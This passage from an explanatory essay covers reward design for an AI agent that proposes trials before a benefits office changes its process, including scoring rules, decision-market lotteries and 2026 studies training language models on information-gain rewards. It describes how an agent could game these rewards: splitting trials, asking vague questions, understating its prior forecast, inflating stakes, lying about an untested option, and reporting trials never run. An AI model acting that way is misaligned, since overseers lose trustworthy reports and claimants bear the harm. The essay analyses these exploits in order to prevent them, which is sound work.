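- **80% trial:** 80% of good changes pass and 80% of bad ones fail.
- **Hard claims:** no bad change passes, but only 55% of good ones do.

The table gives the average reward for each trial.

| What the evaluator rewards | Easy claims | Lenient trial | 80% trial | Hard claims | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each trial (one point) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Easy claims, as the least work |
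| Approval of the full change (one point) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 1.00 | Easy claims, as the least work |
| A passed trial (one point) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.39 | Easy claims |
| Information gain (bits) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.27 | Hard claims |
| Expected value of the trial (units) | 0 | 1.6 | 10 | 0 | 80% trial |
| Measured improvement of the decision (units) | 0 | 1.6 | 10 | 0 | 80% trial |

The manager could refuse any trial whose result can't change the decision. That would rule out the easy claims and the hard claims, but an agent rewarded for approval or a pass would then choose the lenient trial. The lenient trial stops a bad change in 3% of cases and a good one in 1.4%, so it is worth only 1.6 units. If it takes eight weeks, the office loses about 3 units from the delay and would do better with no trial. The evaluator therefore needs to know how much a trial is worth, not just whether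 its result could change the decision.

For the benefits office, the expected value of a trial is

value = P(pass) × max(0, 200q₁ − 100) + P(fail) × max(0, 200q₂ − 100) − 40

where q₁ and q₂ are the chances that the change would succeed after a pass and after a failure. Going ahead gains an average of 200q − 100 units, the office can always keep the old process and gain nothing, and 40 units is what it expects without a trial.

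The evaluator can instead wait for the outcome and measure the improvement directly. The agent earns 100 units if its trial stopped a bad change, loses 100 if it stopped a good one, and earns nothing if the manager's plan stayed the same. The 80% accurate trial stops a bad change in 24% of cases and a good one in 14%, so the agent again earns 10 units on average. This method doesn't require estimating the trial's accuracy in advance, but someone has to find out whether the changes that the trial stopped would have succeeded.

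### Rewards that don't grow when the agent splits a trial

An agent that earns a point for each trial can earn ten points by splitting one trial into ten. A *telescoping reward* removes this incentive, because its sum depends only on the start and the end. The usual method is to give every situation a number, called its potential (Φ), and to reward each step by the change in that number:

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ₁₀ − Φ₉) = Φ₁₀ − Φ₀

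In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied rewards of this kind to help agents learn faster. They proved that adding such a reward to an agent's existing reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. They also showed that any other added reward might change it, unless the developer knows more about the task. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles and collect the reward indefinitely. With a telescoping reward, each circle would have earned nothing.

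If the agent's main reward is for approval, the easy claims are its best choice, and this guarantee means they remain so after the developer adds a bonus of this kind. For a task that ends, the guarantee requires every ending to have the same potential, so the bonuses always add up to the same total. To make the agent prefer informative trials, the evaluator has to make that total depend on what the benefits office learned.

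The economist Robin Hanson's market scoring rule rewards forecasters for how much they improve on the current forecast. Anyone can replace that forecast with a new one. Once the outcome is known, they receive their forecast's score minus the score of the one it replaced. With a logarithmic score, a forecaster who raises the forecast chance that a change will succeed from 0.7 to 0.9 earns log₂(0.9/0.7) = 0.36 bits if it succeeds and loses 1.58 bits if it fails. Splitting the increase into ten steps of 0.02 earns or loses the same total, whereas a flat fee per update would pay ten times as much for ten steps as for one.

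The office also pays the same total if several agents share the steps. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) states that getting estimates from a group costs no more than getting them from one person, so an agent that hands the next district to another agent adds nothing to the office's bill. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) describes the rule as acting like an ordinary scoring rule when few people take part and like an automatic trading partner when many do, so the office could use it with one agent or twenty.

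An evaluator can build a telescoping reward in units too, by using the office's expected payoff as the potential. That payoff is 40 units at the start, 81 after the 80% trial passes and zero after it fails. The agent would earn 41 units for a pass and lose 40 for a failure, for an average gain of 10. This gives the agent an incentive to favor a pass, while rewarding measured improvement would make it favor a failure, since it could then earn something only by stopping the change. The evaluator can avoid both problems by calculating the average gain from the trial's design and giving the agent that amount before anyone sees a result.

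### What happened when researchers trained models on information

Several research groups trained language models on rewards like these in 2026. The models asked questions or searched documents instead of running trials, so the experiments show how well models can learn to look for useful information, but not how they would behave in a benefits office.

Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, used Twenty Questions, in which a player tries to identify a hidden object by asking yes-or-no questions. They rewarded each question for its expected information gain, which they estimated from the model's own guesses about the object. They also gave five points for naming the object and took away one point for each question that didn't name it. A model with 7 billion parameters more than doubled its success rate,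 but one with 14 billion gained only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants.

The skill carried over only weakly to MediQ, a test in which a model questions a simulated patient. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6%, and the larger one's from 54.1% to 54.2%. Hartmann and colleagues didn't separate the effects of the information reward and the points for winning.

In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) scored a model's questions without relying on the model's own beliefs. They fixed a list of 200 animals and had GPT-5 estimate how likely each answer would be for each animal, so the evaluator could calculate how well a question divided the list. The model also learned to reason before asking. Although it trained only on animals, it won more games than the untrained model in all four categories tested.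 When they instead trained a model on its own estimates, without points for winning, it did no better than the untrained model unless they let it reason before each question.

They then trained a separate model on medical versions of the game and tested it on MediQ. Accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7% on skin diseases not on its training list, and from 84.8% to 90.2% in other specialties. GPT-5 made the final diagnosis in every case, so the gain must come from better questions. The size of the gain is uncertain because each group had fewer than 100 cases and the standard errors were 2 to 4 points.

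Kriz and colleagues also found that rewarding the information a question could be *expected* to give usually worked better than rewarding the information it actually gave, though celebrities were an exception. This supports rewarding a trial's design rather than its result. When they rewarded two steps together, a model learned to ask for context that was useless at first but made the next question more informative. An agent would need the same skill to propose the series of three 60% trials described earlier.

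Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, trained models to search for documents before answering. They prove that the reductions in uncertainty from each step add up to the total reduction, but warn that a model can earn a reward for reducing uncertainty by becoming confidently wrong. They therefore rewarded searches for making the correct answer more likely, and averaged the reward over all searches so that extra searches alone earned nothing. Average accuracy on seven sets of questions was 34.6%, compared with 29.9% when only the final answer was rewarded. Accuracy fell to 30.4% and 32.0% at the two highest weights on the search reward.

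### Did the models learn to game these rewards?

*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked directly for reward hacking. Its reward depends on how much a user's reply changes the agent's next action. After the agent acts, the software hides the reply and calculates how likely the same action would have been without it. An agent might exploit this by asking vague questions, such as "Could you tell me more?", that draw long replies.

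In the 10% of turns that earned the most information reward, the agent asked for a specific missing fact, such as an order number, 58.8% of the time and asked a vague question 12.4% of the time. This depended on a safeguard that gives information less weight when some of the agent's attempts at a task turn out better than others. Without the safeguard, the shares were 32.3% specific and 31.2% vague, and the average conversation grew from 10.4 turns to 13.5.

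Rewarding information alone worked poorly. The larger of two models averaged 0.455 across all the tests when trained with both rewards, 0.312 when trained with the information reward alone, and 0.267 before training. The smaller model averaged 0.481, 0.319 and 0.326, so training on information alone made it slightly worse.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) compared two ways of scoring a clarifying question. Both measured how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer, but one used a frozen copy of the model and the other used the model as it trained. The final answers scored 0.795 with the frozen copy and 0.607 with the changing model, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely they matched the correct answers. An agent that helps to score its own trials could similarly make the reward less reliable as it learns.

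The method also penalises needless questions. The model gains 0.3 points for asking when a request is ambiguous, and loses 0.3 for failing to ask or for asking when the request is clear. The trained model asked about 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones. Without these points, it asked about only 17% of ambiguous requests and 4% of clear ones, and roughly twice as many of its questions failed. In one common failure, the model wrote a question and answered it itself without waiting for the user, much as an agent might report a trial it never ran.

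These experiments are fairly good evidence for having something other than the agent do the scoring, and for combining an information reward with a reward for the final outcome. They are weaker evidence about the expected value of a trial, because none of the models had to weigh a small gain in knowledge against harm to real people.

### How could an agent game the better rewards?

An agent can exaggerate how much a trial taught it by understating what it knew beforehand. Suppose it already believes the change has a 0.7 chance of success, but it reports 0.5, runs the easy claims, and then reports 0.7. Hanson's rule would give it 0.12 bits on average even though it learned nothing, about half of what an honest agent earns for the 80% trial. If it first reported 0.1, it would earn 1.5 bits. Understating the starting chance also inflates the trial's expected value in units, because the 80% trial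 is worth 10 units when that chance is 0.7 but 30 when it is 0.5.

The evaluator could take the first forecast from somebody else, or from a record of how similar changes turned out. That record may be short, and it will miss anything special about this change. The evaluator could also reward the accuracy of each forecast separately, instead of the difference in accuracy between them. The agent would then lose 0.12 bits on average by reporting 0.5 at the start, and would gain nothing from it later. However, this gives high rewards for easy forecasts, so the agent shouldn't choose the questions.

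An agent can also inflate the stakes. The 60% trial is worth nothing to the office, but if the agent persuades the evaluator that a failed change would lose 200 units instead of 100, the trial appears to be worth 8. The manager should therefore set the stakes before seeing any proposals. *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that the sponsor of Hanson's rule should choose the number that scales all the payments according to how important the question is. The sponsor can also lower this number once some of the answer becomes public, for example if a neighbouring office publishes its own results.

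Letting the manager estimate the stakes is also risky, because a manager under pressure to save money may leave out the harm to claimants. The agent should be able to argue for different figures, but somebody with nothing to gain or lose from the trial should decide, and the agent should get no reward for winning the argument.

Information gain also has a weakness, because an agent can choose questions with easy answers. The agent can gain a full bit by checking whether the next claim's reference number is odd or even, but perfect knowledge about the change is worth only 0.88 bits. The evaluator can prevent this by scoring only forecasts about outcomes the manager has named, such as the error rate after six months.

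A fixed list of outcomes can leave out the one that matters. Kriz and colleagues trained a model with a list of 100 mammals, then asked it to identify animals of any kind. "Is it a mammal?" is an excellent question about animals in general, but it earned almost no reward with that list. The trained model did worse on other animals than the untrained model, and even did worse on mammals than a model trained with a mixed list. Similarly, if the office's list of possible failures doesn't include mismatched tax records, a trial that would reveal them looks worthless. The agent should be able to suggest additions, and someone else should check that they are plausible.

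False certainty is easier to discourage. If the evaluator rewards any fall in uncertainty, an agent can earn 0.80 bits by moving its forecast from 0.7 to 0.99 without evidence. Under the logarithmic score, which compares the forecast with the outcome, the same move loses an average of 1.1 bits, but the evaluator must wait for the outcome and be able to observe it.

Finally, an agent could overreact to feedback. Kong and colleagues' reward is larger when feedback changes the agent's next action, so an agent might earn more by reversing its recommendation after a chance difference between two groups of fifty claims. A frozen scorer given the correct answer, like Li and colleagues', would not reward this. A developer can provide that answer in a simulated office, but the manager of a real office doesn't know it.

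### How can anyone score a change that never happens?

In a simulation, the evaluator can make the change on a copy of the office and see what would have happened. If a real office keeps the old process, nobody finds out whether the change would have worked, so the agent's forecast goes unscored. This affects measured improvement even more, because that measure depends entirely on changes that a trial stopped.

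Agents can exploit this. Suppose the office must choose between tax records and bank data, with 100 units to gain or lose either way, and the manager picks whichever has the better forecast. The current forecasts are 0.7 for tax records, which is accurate, and 0.3 for bank data. The agent knows that the true chance for bank data is 0.6.

If the agent corrects the bank forecast honestly, the manager still picks tax records, so nobody tests the correction and the agent earns nothing. But if the agent also falsely lowers the forecast for tax records to 0.5, the manager picks bank data, and the agent earns 0.28 bits on average for its correction. Nobody tests the lie about tax records, and the office's expected gain falls from 40 units to 20.

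Othman and Sandholm analysed managers who always choose the action with the highest chance of success. They proved that no symmetric scoring rule (one that treats success and failure alike) gives a forecaster good incentives in this situation, but they constructed another rule that works for a single forecaster. They also found that an agent can always benefit from exaggerating in a *decision market*, where several agents trade on forecasts about each possible action.

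A lottery can restore the incentive to be honest. The manager usually takes the action with the better forecast but takes the other one with a small, known probability, such as 5%. When the manager takes that other action, the evaluator multiplies the agent's score by 20. The average score for each forecast is then 0.05 × 20 = 1 times its normal value, so the agent gains nothing by influencing which action the manager takes. In the example, an honest agent now earns 0.28 bits on average, but only 0.16 if it tells the lie about tax records.

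*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) notes that decision markets based on scoring rules can offer incentives like those of a well-designed prediction market, and describes how to run one by trading securities. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022), simulated agents that each held part of the relevant information used decision market scores to learn to solve a decision problem.

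The lottery would lose the benefits office only a small part of the trial's value. The office already knows how the old process performs, so it needs the lottery only when it would otherwise keep that process. Going ahead after a failed 80% trial loses an average of 26 units. Doing this one time in twenty loses an average of 1.3 units per failed trial, or about 0.5 units per trial overall, compared with the trial's value of 10.

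But the harm in a single case could be much larger than those averages. A manager would struggle to explain to thousands of families that the office had used a lottery to decide to adopt a process that failed its trial, and the lottery works only if the manager follows its result. A 1% lottery would reduce the average loss to 0.1 units, but the evaluator would have to multiply the scores by 100, so a few rare cases would dominate the agent's training.

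The office could instead use the lottery to decide when to keep measuring after a failed trial. When a trial is selected, the office could process another random sample of claims both ways and pay only what the old process decides, as in the comparison described earlier. The evaluator would then score a forecast of the software's errors rather than of the whole change.

### Could the evaluator pay nothing for trials?

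The evaluator could avoid these formulas by rewarding only what the office achieves, giving one point for a successful change, minus one for a failed change and none if the office keeps the old process, as before. The lenient trial then raises the agent's average from 0.40 points to 0.42, while the 80% trial raises it to 0.50. The agent therefore has a reason to choose the more useful trial and gains nothing by proposing one for show.

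If slower changes earn fewer points, this reward also accounts for delay. It works without a lottery for recommendations, because the agent does best when the office takes the best action. It gives the agent little reason to report exact probabilities, but the manager may not need them.

The main difficulty is noise, because the 80% trial adds only 0.1 points on average, while the result of a single change can be anything from −1 to +1. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, an evaluator would need about 950 decisions with the trial and 950 without it. A developer can run that many in a simulation, but a real office may make only a few such changes a year.

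Outcomes can also fail to distinguish between attempts. At the start of Kong and colleagues' training, the larger model earned the same outcome score on every attempt in 31% to 76% of groups of attempts at the same task, depending on the test. GRPO trains a model on differences within a group, so the outcomes in those groups provided no training signal. This is one reason adding an information reward helped.

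Rare disasters are a more serious problem. Suppose one change in a thousand would stop everybody's payments, causing a loss of 20,000 units. Running a trial that always detects this danger loses 2 units but prevents an average loss of 20, so it is well worth doing. But an agent that trains on 500 changes has a 61% chance of never encountering a disaster. In that case, it would only have seen the trial lose 2 units each time.

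More training doesn't necessarily help, because GRPO divides the scores by their spread. Suppose four of the agent's eight attempts at each task include the trial. In 999 tasks out of 1,000, those four score 2 units less than the others, so GRPO gives them −1 and the others +1. In the dangerous task, the four with the trial score nearly 20,000 units more, but dividing by a correspondingly large spread still gives them only +1 and the others −1. The disaster therefore counts no more than the 2-unit loss from an ordinary trial, and training would teach the agent to skip the trial, however long it continued.

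A developer could leave out the division, but a single disaster might then overwhelm everything else the agent had learned. The developer could instead make dangerous changes more common in training, but the agent may then overestimate the danger and propose unnecessary trials unless the developer reduces the weight of those tasks to match. The developer could also reward the agent for the trial's expected value, which includes the 20,000 units whether or not a disaster happens. The last two remedies require somebody to anticipate the danger, and the first helps only if the disaster occurs during training.

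Outcomes are a useful check on the other rewards, but probably not enough by themselves. An evaluator could base the reward mainly on a trial's expected value, then compare its estimates with what later happens. If changes that pass "80% trials" keep failing, the estimates are wrong and the reward needs correcting.

### A scoring sheet for the benefits office

Before seeing a proposal, the manager fills in the first part of the sheet with a 0.7 chance of success, 100 units to gain or lose, and benefits that build up evenly over two years. The evaluator then uses a simulation that the agent can't edit to estimate how often good and bad changes would pass each trial. In this example, every trial except the easy-claims trial takes eight weeks and needs 2 units' worth of checking by caseworkers.

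| Proposal | Average payoff | Cost of delay | Cost of checking | Net gain over no trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trial | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy claims, two days | 40 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Lenient trial | 41.6 | 3.2 | 2 | −3.6 |
| 80% trial | 50 | 3.8 | 2 | 4.2 |
| Full trial, 2,000 claims in each group | 62 | 4.8 | 2 | 15 |

The agent's score is the net gain of its proposal minus the net gain of the best option on the sheet, so the highest possible score is zero. The best option may be to run no trial. If the office could reverse a failed change for a loss of only 20 units, as in the earlier example, every trial would result in a net loss.

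| Proposal | Score for the original change | Score if the change is easy to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| No trial | −15 | 0 |
| Easy claims | −15 | −0.2 |
| Lenient trial | −19 | −7 |
| 80% trial | −11 | −7 |
| Full trial | 0 | −4 |

An agent gets the same score for correctly recommending no trial as for correctly proposing the full trial. When it recommends no trial, it should name the entry that makes one unnecessary, such as the low cost of reversal, so that the manager can check it. Giving this explanation doesn't add to its score. If the agent finds a better design than any on the sheet, it will score above zero, and the evaluator should add that design to the sheet for next time.

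The evaluator can score the agent's recommendation in the same units. After the full trial fails, the change has only a 5% chance of success and would lose an average of 91 units, so an agent that recommends it anyway loses 91 points. The full trial fails 24% of the time, so an agent that always recommends the change loses about 22 points on average, which is the trial's entire value. Because most trials pass, the evaluator should sometimes show the agent altered results to find out what it would do after a failure.

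The evaluator fills in one sheet for a whole series of trials, with the combined pass rates and total costs. Splitting the full trial into ten parts doesn't make its information more valuable. If the parts ran one after another for eight weeks each, they would take up 77% of the two years and reduce the average payoff from 62 units to 14, below the 40 units from going ahead immediately.

The starting chance is the entry most open to dispute, so the evaluator should try several values. If it is 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, the 80% trial is worth 20, 10 or 0 units before costs, and the full trial is worth 29, 22 or 14. The full trial is better at all three values, so the manager can choose between the trials without agreeing on the starting chance. A proposal that looks good only at 0.6 needs more evidence for that figure, and the evidence shouldn't come only from the agent that made the proposal.
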